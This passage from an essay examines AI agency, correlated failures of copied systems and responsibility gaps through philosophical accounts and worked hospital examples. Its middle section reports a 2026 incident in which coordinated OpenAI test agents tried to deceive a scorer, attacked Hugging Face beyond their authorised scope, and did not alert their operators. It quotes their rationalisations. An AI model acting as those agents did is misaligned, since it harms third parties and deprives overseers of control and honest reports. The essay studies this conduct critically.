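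Caution is therefore defensible for a dispatcher who faces the choice once, but very hard to defend as a policy for 1,000 cases. The system can follow only one attitude to risk. If it follows the dispatchers', perhaps through a setting they can adjust, more people will almost certainly die. If it follows the designer's, dispatchers will have to accept decisions they would have rejected, and companies or governments will control choices that many separate people used to make. Thoma adds that this makes it harder to divide responsibility. It seems unfair to blame a dispatcher for a gamble that makes sense only as part of the designer's policy.

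Thoma leaves open which perspective should take priority. The results-only view clearly favors the designer's, and there is a good argument for this that doesn't depend on large numbers. Four people are in danger at the two accidents. Someone who is equally likely to be any of them has a 25% chance of survival if the crew plays safe and a 30% chance if it gambles, so before the accidents happen, all four should want the crew to gamble.

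That argument fails if people know in advance where they are likely to be. A woman who lives alone at the end of a mountain road will nearly always be the single person at the first accident. Under the designer's policy, the ambulance will pass her over whenever a larger group has a 40% chance. An assessor can't see this from the total number of lives saved, so even one who accepted the designer's perspective would need to check who bears the losses.

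### When every copy fails together

The designer's near-certainty also depends on the 1,000 gambles being independent. This is reasonable if they fail for unrelated reasons, such as a blocked road in one town and a burst tyre in another. It is less reasonable if every ambulance service uses a copy of the same system, because a fault in how that system estimates the chance of a rescue could make the gamble a bad one everywhere.

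Statisticians measure how strongly outcomes go together by their correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Here is what happens to the 1,000 gambles as the correlation between any two of them rises:

| Correlation | Average saved | Standard deviation | Chance of saving fewer than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 46 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
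| 0.01 | 1,200 | 154 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 467 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,470 | 6 in 10 |

The average never changes, but even a slight correlation removes most of the assurance of a better result. In the bottom row, the designer has a 40% chance of saving 3,000 people and a 60% chance of saving none. This is the dispatcher's choice with the number of lives multiplied by 1,000, so if caution was defensible for the dispatcher, it is defensible for the designer too. Someone who counts only expected lives would still gamble, but could no longer say the policy was almost sure to turn out better.

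People make correlated mistakes too. Nurses learn from the same textbooks, and a whole city of drivers can misjudge the same ice. But nurses differ in experience and temperament, so one may notice what the others miss, whereas identical copies of a program will usually make the same mistake in the same situation. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle flooding. Suspending the service was the right response, and it is easy for a taxi company, but it would be much harder for a region whose ambulances all depended on one system.

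Correlated faults also make a good safety record less reassuring. Suppose a ranking system installed in many hospitals works perfectly in most years but has a 1-in-25 chance each year of a fault that kills 50 patients. On average, it causes 2 deaths a year. There is about an 82% chance that it will kill nobody in its first five years, and an assessor who then compared its record with that of nurses who caused 2.5 deaths a year would think it had eliminated these deaths. The true improvement is half a death a year on average, and the hospitals have accepted the risk of a disaster that the nurses' scattered mistakes would be very unlikely to produce.

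An assessor can look for this danger before it happens. The hospitals could install each update in one department first, test whether all copies of the system fail on unusual cases, and keep enough nurses in practice to order the queue by hand. These precautions cost money every year and would probably not change the death rate in most years, so a hospital that looked only at last year's figures would be tempted to cut them.

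## What a system without agency lacks

Even someone who judges the hospital's systems only by results has a reason to ask whether any of them is an agent. Last year's deaths are a good guide to next year's if a system keeps doing what it did, but a worse one if it can find new ways to reach a goal. But "lacks agency" can mean that a system has no goals, makes no plans, takes no account of consequences or can't fairly be blamed, and one of these can be true without the others.

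Four machines in the hospital are the test cases. A thermostat keeps a ward at 21°C. An image classifier labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". A chatbot answers patients' questions about their medicines and can do nothing else. The four-hour agent chooses and carries out its own steps to keep waits short.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that whether something is an action depends on how it was caused. A man puts money into a vending machine because he wants a drink and believes the machine will give him one. The belief and the desire are his reason for acting, and they also cause him to act. On this account, a thing without beliefs and desires can have effects, but it has no reasons for what it does. For example, a sensor and a switch fully explain why a thermostat turned the heating on.

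The belief and desire must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose a guest plans to drop a glass to distract people at a party, and the thought makes her so nervous that the glass slips. Her belief and desire caused the glass to fall, but she didn't drop it on purpose. Philosophers have not found a rule that excludes every such case. AI agents that write out their reasoning raise a similar problem, because the written reasons may fit what the system does without having produced it.

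Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that agents need intentions as well as beliefs and desires, and that an intention is more than a strong desire. A man may want a drink and still walk past a vending machine because he is cutting down on sugar. Once he intends to buy one, the question is settled unless something makes him reconsider, and he starts working out where the nearest machine is and whether he has change. A system with beliefs and desires but no intentions could still do harm, but it would be less likely to pursue a harmful plan for a week, working around each obstacle.

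Daniel Dennett's "intentional strategy" is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He thought that if this reliably works, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and that it was a mistake to look for a special ingredient inside it. On this view, lacking agency only means that the strategy doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do.

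This seems to make the thermostat an agent, since we could describe it as thinking the ward is cold and wanting it warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a "unity condition" that helps exclude it. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that it wants food does. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants warmth adds nothing.

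### Parts, causes and degrees

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are and states that encode how it would like things to be, and it must be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on what it represents. Unlike Dennett, List thinks these states must really exist inside the agent. On his account, a system that lacks any one of these lacks agency. The X-ray classifier represents lungs, but it has no state that encodes how it would like anyone's lungs to be. An engineer could, in principle, discover this before the hospital used it.

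List's conditions don't clearly exclude the thermostat, which has a reading, a setting and a switch. A causal test that Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022 excludes it more clearly. By this test, a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. If an electrician swapped two wires so that the thermostat's signal for heat started the air conditioning, the thermostat would keep signaling for heat as the ward got colder. The four-hour agent, by contrast, would stop calling in extra staff if it found that doing so made waits longer.

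Whether a system passes the test depends on what one counts as part of it. A designer who knew about the swapped wires would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its designer together pass. A system can also adapt during training. A chatbot trained only to predict text would give the same answers whatever effect they had on readers, but one trained on users' ratings would have turned out differently if users had reacted differently.

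A system that fails this test takes no account of the consequences of what it does, which makes it safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. The X-ray classifier will never mislabel scans to avoid being replaced, but it will also keep labeling them in the same way if a new scanner makes its labels worthless.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton doubt that there is a single line to draw. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

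- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the things one could do
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- estimating the value of each available behaviour
- choosing what to do on that basis
- planning a series of actions and keeping track of them
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and starts itself when dust builds up has them to a low degree, as does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner and the larva are agents, as long as people remember how limited they are. On this account, saying that a system lacks agency is incomplete without saying which capacities it lacks.

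Here is how the four machines fare:

| Account | Thermostat | Image classifier | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: beliefs and desires cause what it does | No | No desires | Disputed | Yes, if a machine's states can be beliefs and desires |
| Bratman: it also has intentions | No | No | For one conversation at most | Yes, if keeping to a plan is enough |
| Dennett: treating it as rational helps to predict it | Barely | Barely | Often | Yes |
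| List: it represents, has goals and acts on both | In a very thin sense | No goals | Perhaps, but it acts only through words | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: it would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | No | Partly, if trained on users' reactions | Yes |
| Chai and Railton: seven capacities | A crude representation and goal | Representation, and learning during training | Several, but little planning or autonomy | All seven to some degree |

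The chatbot is the hardest case, and it may soon do more than chat. If the hospital lets the same language model order prescriptions and check the next day whether they have arrived, the model will have most of what the last column describes.

### Responding to norms as reasons

A burglar is an agent on every one of these accounts, but moral agency requires something more. Two nurses might both keep accurate records of waiting times, one because false records would wrong the patients and the other because managers check. They behave alike until the checks stop. For the first nurse, the wrongness of falsifying is itself a reason against it, even where nobody has written a rule. This is roughly what Wolf thinks JoJo, the dictator's son, never had.

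List distinguishes moral agents from merely intentional agents. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if there is an arrangement to transfer liability. Whether any AI system could function as a moral agent is disputed.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that systems built by optimisation can never have agency. Sarma compares a witness with an accurate recording. Both may show a court that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth and can break it.

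Sarma argues that any finite system makes mistakes under pressure, so it needs a monitor to stop it before it crosses a boundary. If this monitor works by further reasoning, it relies on the same abilities that may be failing. It would then need a monitor of its own, and so on without end. Sarma concludes that the monitor must interrupt the system directly, as pain makes a person pull a hand off a stove. The system must therefore have some boundaries that it won't trade for anything else, and it must be able to halt at them even when continuing seems likely to produce the best result.

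Sarma thinks the usual way of training language models rules out both. People compare the model's answers, and developers build a second model that predicts these preferences as a single number, the reward. The training method needs one overall score, so accuracy, politeness and safety all have to go into that number. In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user adds 10. The model will sacrifice accuracy once that brings 101 points of user satisfaction. It also never really halts, since a refusal is just the answer that scored highest. Sarma thinks this is why people can get around refusals by rewording a request.

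Sarma's evidence is that language models flatter users, invent facts and give reasons that did not lead to their conclusions. In a 2023 American case, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and the answer was yes.

### Whether Sarma's argument works

A model will trade accuracy for 101 points of satisfaction only if it can get that many. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 10 points, the model will always choose accuracy, even though both are measured on one scale. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference and not a true boundary, but the two would lead to the same behaviour. A stronger objection is that developers can't be sure their training has produced such a cap.

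A more serious problem is that the argument applies only to systems in which maximising a score determines every step. That describes training fairly well, but a language model in use calculates how likely each possible next word is, rather than its reward, using the settings produced by training.

Sarma draws this same distinction to avoid concluding that people aren't agents either. Evolution also selected for a single quantity, reproductive success. But according to Sarma, the creatures it produced run on inherited mechanisms and don't calculate their fitness, and some of those mechanisms let people override an impulse. Training might leave a similar mechanism in a neural network. Whether it has done so depends on the particular network and can't be worked out from the mathematics of optimisation.

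Sarma also holds that outside observation can show this capacity is absent but never that it is present. People also flatter, invent facts and make up reasons, yet Sarma treats their failures as lapses in a capacity they still have. Treating the same behaviour as proof of absence in a machine but as a lapse in a person requires some other difference between the two.

Sarma describes an autopilot that flies on through contradictory instrument readings that would alarm a human pilot into stopping. The opposite happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after its airspeed readings became inconsistent and the human pilots then stalled the plane. An autopilot isn't a language model, but this case shows that engineers can build a machine that halts. Sarma would count a halt that engineers added from outside as management of the machine, not as the machine's own response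 to a norm. That distinction may matter for blame, but it doesn't affect whether the halt protects the passengers.

Chai and Railton are more hopeful. They think AI agents could learn to regulate themselves by norms much as children do, through practice in judging situations. They point out that companies can follow or break norms and respond to penalties without having a unified mind or moral feelings. This standard is lower than Sarma's, since a company that obeys the law only to avoid fines is like the nurse who fears the managers' checks. Chai and Railton also admit that AI agents lack an evolved concern for others to build on, and that research into suitable training is only beginning.

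Sarma hasn't shown that AI systems can't respond to norms, though nobody has shown that any of them do. The argument still gives the hospital a good reason not to assume that a system trained to refuse an action is unable to take it.

### Agency as a relation

In *Agents Without Agency*, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle argue that agency arises in dealings between people, or between people and machines, and depends on who treats whom as answerable. They reject the view, shared by everyone cited so far, that agency is something a system has or lacks. They also consider it nonsense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", because there is no quantity inside a model to increase.

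Timaite and Castelle borrow an account of agency from linguistic anthropology that divides it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, to design it for a purpose and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame one's behaviour and recognise one's rights and duties. When Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research, all six included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability.

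On this view, a system without agency lacks a place in the practice of asking for and giving reasons. The same system can have such a place in one setting but not in another. Timaite and Castelle cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

This explains a lot about blame but less about danger. If the four-hour agent sends an ambulance to the wrong hospital, the patient's treatment is delayed just as much whether the staff think of the agent as a colleague or as a program. Their view of it can still affect the risk indirectly, because they may check a trusted colleague's work less carefully than a machine's output.

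### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and wrote.

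OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the practice programs could not be broken into that way, so many agents could not complete their tasks honestly.

About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by handing in the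 data.

Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one noted. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents rarely acted on such doubts, but one judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

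None of the agents alerted OpenAI's staff or anyone else. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user," and did not look for a way to notify anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

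The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds comes from automated searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, although the quotations support it. Three people couldn't read all the material, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attackers also used. The investigators warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception.

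### What each account makes of the attack

The strongest evidence that these systems had something like beliefs is that they acted on a false one. Hundreds of agents worked for days to deceive a scorer that did not exist, which can be explained only by how they represented OpenAI's test, not by facts about the test alone. Someone using Dennett's strategy, who knew what the agents had read about the test and assumed they wanted to pass, could have predicted much of this work. For List, such behavior is a sign of real representational states.

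Bratman's intentions also have a counterpart in AI agents. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own chance of passing. It tried to put this off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. It noted a reluctance to waste its remaining budget, then wrote "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently went ahead. If its written reasoning reflects what moved it, its commitment held even after it no longer wanted to keep it.

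The agents would also pass Kenton and colleagues' test. After one of them tried a risky experiment and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it and became much more careful. The agent that had assigned much of the earlier work treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the practice programs. When the agents it sent found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. The agents did well on every capacity on Chai and Railton's list, including autonomy, since many ran for days without supervision.

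The group may have been an agent too. The message board had coordinators, owners of particular jobs, and rules for holds and vetoes, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. List's conditions can apply to a group as well as to its members. As with the five hospitals' agents, testing one agent at a time would have missed this.

The attack looks like what Sarma would predict, since the agents recognised a boundary and then crossed it on the grounds that the task was impossible and others were already doing it. But people make the same excuse, and the veto and the refusal look like responses to a norm. Sarma could call those mimicry, but then the theory would fit whatever the agents did. The agents differed from people in how rarely they objected. It would be astonishing if 700 people attacked a company for days and not one told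 anybody outside.

The relational view draws attention to how the agents treated one another. They apologised for false alarms, asked for consent, reminded each other of promises and eventually signed messages to prove who had sent them. Among themselves they had most of what Timaite and Castelle mean by accountability, but none of this made them answerable to Hugging Face. If people now say that "the agents did it", Timaite and Castelle would ask whether saying so helps the company that ran them.

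### What changes the risk and what changes the blame

A thousand image classifiers could not have attacked Hugging Face, because all they can do is label pictures. Any harm would have come from wrong labels. Planning, autonomy and sensitivity to consequences change the size of a risk because they let a system cause harm far outside its task. Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking depends on these capacities. A system without them is not always safer, as the case of the patients in the freezing ward shows, but its failures are easier to foresee.

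The risk is the same whether a machine has real beliefs and desires or only states that behave like them. Hugging Face had the same break-in to deal with either way. The distinction does matter for blame, which depends partly on what someone knew or could have known. If the agents produced sentences about limits but understood nothing, nobody could blame them for ignoring those limits.

It is harder to say whether the ability to respond to norms affects risk or only blame. Two AI agents that would behave identically in every possible situation carry the same risk, even if one avoids falsifying records because it grasps that this is wrong and the other because training has made it do so. Only the first could deserve blame if it slipped. But no one can test every situation, and an aversion produced by training may give way under pressures that the training never included. The risk depends on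 how much pressure the good behaviour can withstand, and a hospital can measure some of that without settling what the system understands. It could give the four-hour agent a target that it can't meet honestly, surround it with other agents that are already falsifying their records, and run the test many times. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on the same model, so a single refusal would be little evidence of what the next copy will do.

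## Whether AI decisions leave harms with no one responsible

If machines can't respond to moral reasons, it makes no sense to blame them, so people look for someone behind the machine who deserves the blame. After the death in the waiting room, they would find several candidates, because a manager had left a warning unread and nobody was walking round to look at the patients. But a patient could still die in a hospital that avoided all these mistakes.

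Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank patients by urgency, and the system keeps learning while in use. Over several months it correctly learns that patients who arrive by taxi usually need less urgent care than those who arrive by ambulance, and it starts to rank them lower. Then the ambulance crews go on strike, very sick people come by taxi, and a man dies near the bottom of the list. It is hard to name anyone responsible for his death, because the developer had tested the system thoroughly, the hospital had reviewed its results every week, and the nurse at the desk had no reason to think anything was wrong.

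### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such cases more and more common. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do in the light of them.
2. The maker and the operator of an ordinary machine have this control, because they can predict what it will do.
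3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or prevent some of the things it does.
4. Nobody else has enough control either.
5. Therefore some machines do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs can't do their work.

Matthias illustrates ordinary control with a candle. If a man burns his house down with one, he is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Machines that learn do not fit this division. The lifts in an office tower can learn the building's traffic by trial and error, so they will make mistakes as they learn. If one strands an executive on the 34th floor and he misses an important meeting, Matthias thinks the manufacturer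 can fairly say that nobody could have predicted it.

Adding a human supervisor often won't help, because the machine may have information the supervisor lacks or act too quickly for the supervisor to intervene. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

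The third premise is true, but it may not be enough. The hospital could have predicted that its system would learn some shortcut that failed when conditions changed, even though it could not have predicted that the system would learn to neglect taxi passengers. Matthias answers that statistical knowledge of this kind cannot guarantee that a particular error won't happen. This answer in effect requires people to foresee the specific harm, but a man who drives past a school at 90 miles an hour deserves blame without knowing which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one. Whether the hospital is like this driver depends on how large the risk was and how much the hospital did to reduce it.

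### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because the system calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI system does it.

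When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, its programmers should be held responsible if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that this could happen, or the weapon may have learned to do it from experience. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon out, much as an officer does by firing artillery that may land off target, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer. If the machine could suffer as people do, there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers.

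Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can decide to kill but can't fully understand what they are doing. He concludes that armies should not use them, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death. An army that used them would wrong either the victims, by leaving nobody to answer for their deaths, or the commanding officer, by punishing him for something he did not control.

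The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is his claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. A woman who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer could have refused. Sparrow could reply that she wanted the death, whereas the officer who deployed the weapon did not want a war crime. That makes the officer less guilty than her, but not innocent if he knew that the weapon might commit one.

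### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of the ways responsibility can be lacking.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
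| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | Private contractors can't or won't say why their software made mistakes with welfare benefits in some US states |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | A manager at an IT company sincerely believes that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern |

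One of these gaps can exist without the others. The woman's family can blame the manager who filed the report without reading it, but the hospital may still be unable to tell them why the system ranked her nineteenth. Software that explained the ranking would help the hospital answer them, but it would not make anyone culpable in the taxi case or make an indifferent manager care.

Like Johnson and Verdicchio, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value blame partly because it makes people more careful. They add that when nobody is to blame, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may blame a scapegoat instead. But they accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and do no moral harm.

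### Replies to Matthias

Some philosophers accept that learning machines are unpredictable but reject Matthias's first premise, which makes control a condition of all responsibility. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Blame is only one part of that practice. The taxi passenger's family can still demand an explanation, and the hospital can still correct the system. Matthias could agree and reply that his gap was about blame.

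Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also rejects the first premise. Goetze proposes that the people who build a system are "morally entangled" with what it does, which is a form of vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for what another has done. A father whose small son breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but he would behave badly if he shrugged and said that he hadn't thrown the ball. By the same reasoning, the developer should answer to the taxi passenger's family and try to make amends, even if it could not have foreseen his death. This would give the family much of what they want, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who was looking for someone an army could fairly punish.

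Kiener (2025) rejects the fourth premise. He argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. The practical difficulty is then deciding what to demand from each of them.

John Danaher accepts Matthias's conclusion but denies that it is always bad news. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and that making them is a heavy burden. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two accidents has to leave someone without help. If a machine chooses, no dispatcher bears that burden. But whoever set the machine's policy made the choice in advance, so they bear some of the burden instead. Companies might also describe avoidable deaths as the result of tragic choices.

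Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss another reply, by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept the conclusion but deny that it is new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people don't think that having no one to blame is a reason to stop building them. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept AI, provided the risk is as low as is technically feasible and no one bears an unfair share of it.

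This seems the best reply to Matthias, because it challenges his argument whether or not the hospital took reasonable care over its learning system. If it did, the man's death was an accident, and it isn't clear that anyone should be blamed. If it didn't, someone was negligent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, but courts and developers are still arguing about standards for AI. Until they agree, people who took too little care can plausibly say that they did all that anyone could expect. That leaves a real gap in responsibility, though better standards could close much of it.

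Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, observe that these disagreements repeat older ones about responsibility, including how much it depends on attitudes such as resentment. That helps explain why learning more about AI has not settled them.

### What AI adds to an old problem

Large organisations caused harms with no clear culprit long before AI. In a hospital, for example, a clerk might order cheaper heart monitors, a manager might shorten the overlap between shifts, and a doctor might write an ambiguous note. These choices could each be reasonable and still combine to kill a patient. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

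AI increases the number of people and systems that contribute to a decision. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that several sets of instructions can shape one act by an AI agent, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model itself has generated, and output from tools and other agents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that AI in public offices also moves discretion from the caseworkers citizens used to meet to programmers and data analysts, whom they never see.

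The more important change is that a person no longer makes the judgement at some steps. When a nurse put a patient nineteenth, the family could ask her why, even if she was not to blame. She might also have noticed that the patient looked grey and changed her mind. When the ranking system puts the patient nineteenth, nobody has made that particular judgement, though the developer can explain how it built the system and the hospital can explain why it bought it.

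On the other hand, software can make investigation easier. If the hospital has kept the version of the system it used and the data the system received, investigators can rerun the decision with one detail changed, which they can't do with a nurse's decision. They could find out within minutes whether the man would have moved up the list if he had arrived by ambulance.

AI may also produce harms with no organisation behind them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a remedy from the law of the sea for agents whose owners are dead or hidden. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if its owners never appear. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or stop its software from running. If the agent had any money, this would compensate victims without implying that the agent deserved blame.

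According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If so, part of the problem is that some people escape responsibility they could fairly bear, rather than that nobody could bear it.

### Degrees of responsibility

When several parties fail, it would help to know how much each contributed. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure:

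degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own act became decisive. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter became decisive, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

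Suppose the developer skips a test, the hospital cancels its safety round, and the nurse ignores a patient's complaint of chest pain. If any one of them could have saved the patient by acting properly, each failure was decisive, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1.

In another version, any one of three failures is enough to kill the patient. The developer's software deletes the patient from the list, the hospital has set up its screens in a way that would have hidden the entry anyway, and the nurse has typed the wrong name. Correcting the nurse's mistake would save the patient only if the other two failures were also corrected, so k is 2 and her degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same is true of the developer and the hospital.

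These numbers can't be shares of blame, because they add up to 3 in one case and 1 in the other. In the second case, each party's number also falls as more parties fail, so a company could lower its number by working with careless partners. If ten parties had each made a fatal mistake, the nurse's degree would be 1/10, although she would have done the same thing.

Chockler and Halpern therefore calculate blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it believed before it acted. If the nurse who ignored the chest pain thought there was a 1% chance that the other two safeguards had failed, her degree of blame is 0.01. A developer who knew the hospital had no other safeguards would have a degree of blame close to 1. This is closer to what people mean by blame, but it assigns little blame to anyone who too readily assumed that others were careful.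 An investigator can avoid this by using the beliefs a reasonable nurse would have had instead of the nurse's actual beliefs.

### Groups in which no one could have prevented the harm

Some logicians use a stricter test. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for an outcome only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever everyone else did. Applied to the three failures, this gives a sharper contrast:

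| Situation | Degree for each party | Parties who could have guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them could have prevented the death | 1 | All three |
| Any single failure was enough to cause it | 1/3 | None, if they act independently |

Jiang and Naumov call the case in the top row diffusion, using the word more narrowly than Critch and Russell do, and regard it as a problem because each party can blame the others. The bottom row is a responsibility gap, which can arise without any machine being involved and even when every member of the group has behaved badly.

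Having people decide in a known order can remove the gap in responsibility. If the developer and the hospital have done their jobs and the nurse knows it, she can guarantee the patient's safety, so she is responsible if she fails. But a known order doesn't always remove the gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have said no. By this test, neither is responsible for the execution of an innocent person.

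Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. If the board had supported clemency, the governor alone would have decided and would clearly have been responsible for a refusal. The board is therefore "second-order" responsible. They prove that if each of n parties acts once, in order and knowing what came before, someone is always responsible at order n or lower. In the hospital, a developer that makes the first fatal mistake may be third-order responsible, because if it had done its job, the hospital or the nurse would have been responsible at a lower order for any later death.

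This theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it concerns who could have made responsibility clear, which isn't the same as who deserves blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. By the strict test, the lorry driver was not responsible, but the uncle was, because he could have avoided the crash by driving on. Most people would want to know whether the lorry had been following too closely, which the model leaves out.

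The results are more useful for designing decision procedures. Jiang and Naumov cite an earlier proof that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gap only if some participant can at some point settle the outcome either way, however events unfold. A hospital could arrange this by giving a nurse the authority, information and time to overrule the ranking. A complicated arrangement of staff and AI agents would be hard to check, though. Jiang and Naumov prove that determining whether a procedure can leave a gap is Π₃-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

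### The "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much bolder claim. They say that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four minimal requirements:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
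- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents keep responding to each other, as when a doctor reviews a program's advice and the program then adjusts to the doctor's corrections. It measures an AI agent's autonomy, a, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The least autonomous AI agent in the loop sets the value of a. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − a. If the loop has n members, the most responsibility they can bear together is

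n × (1 − a)

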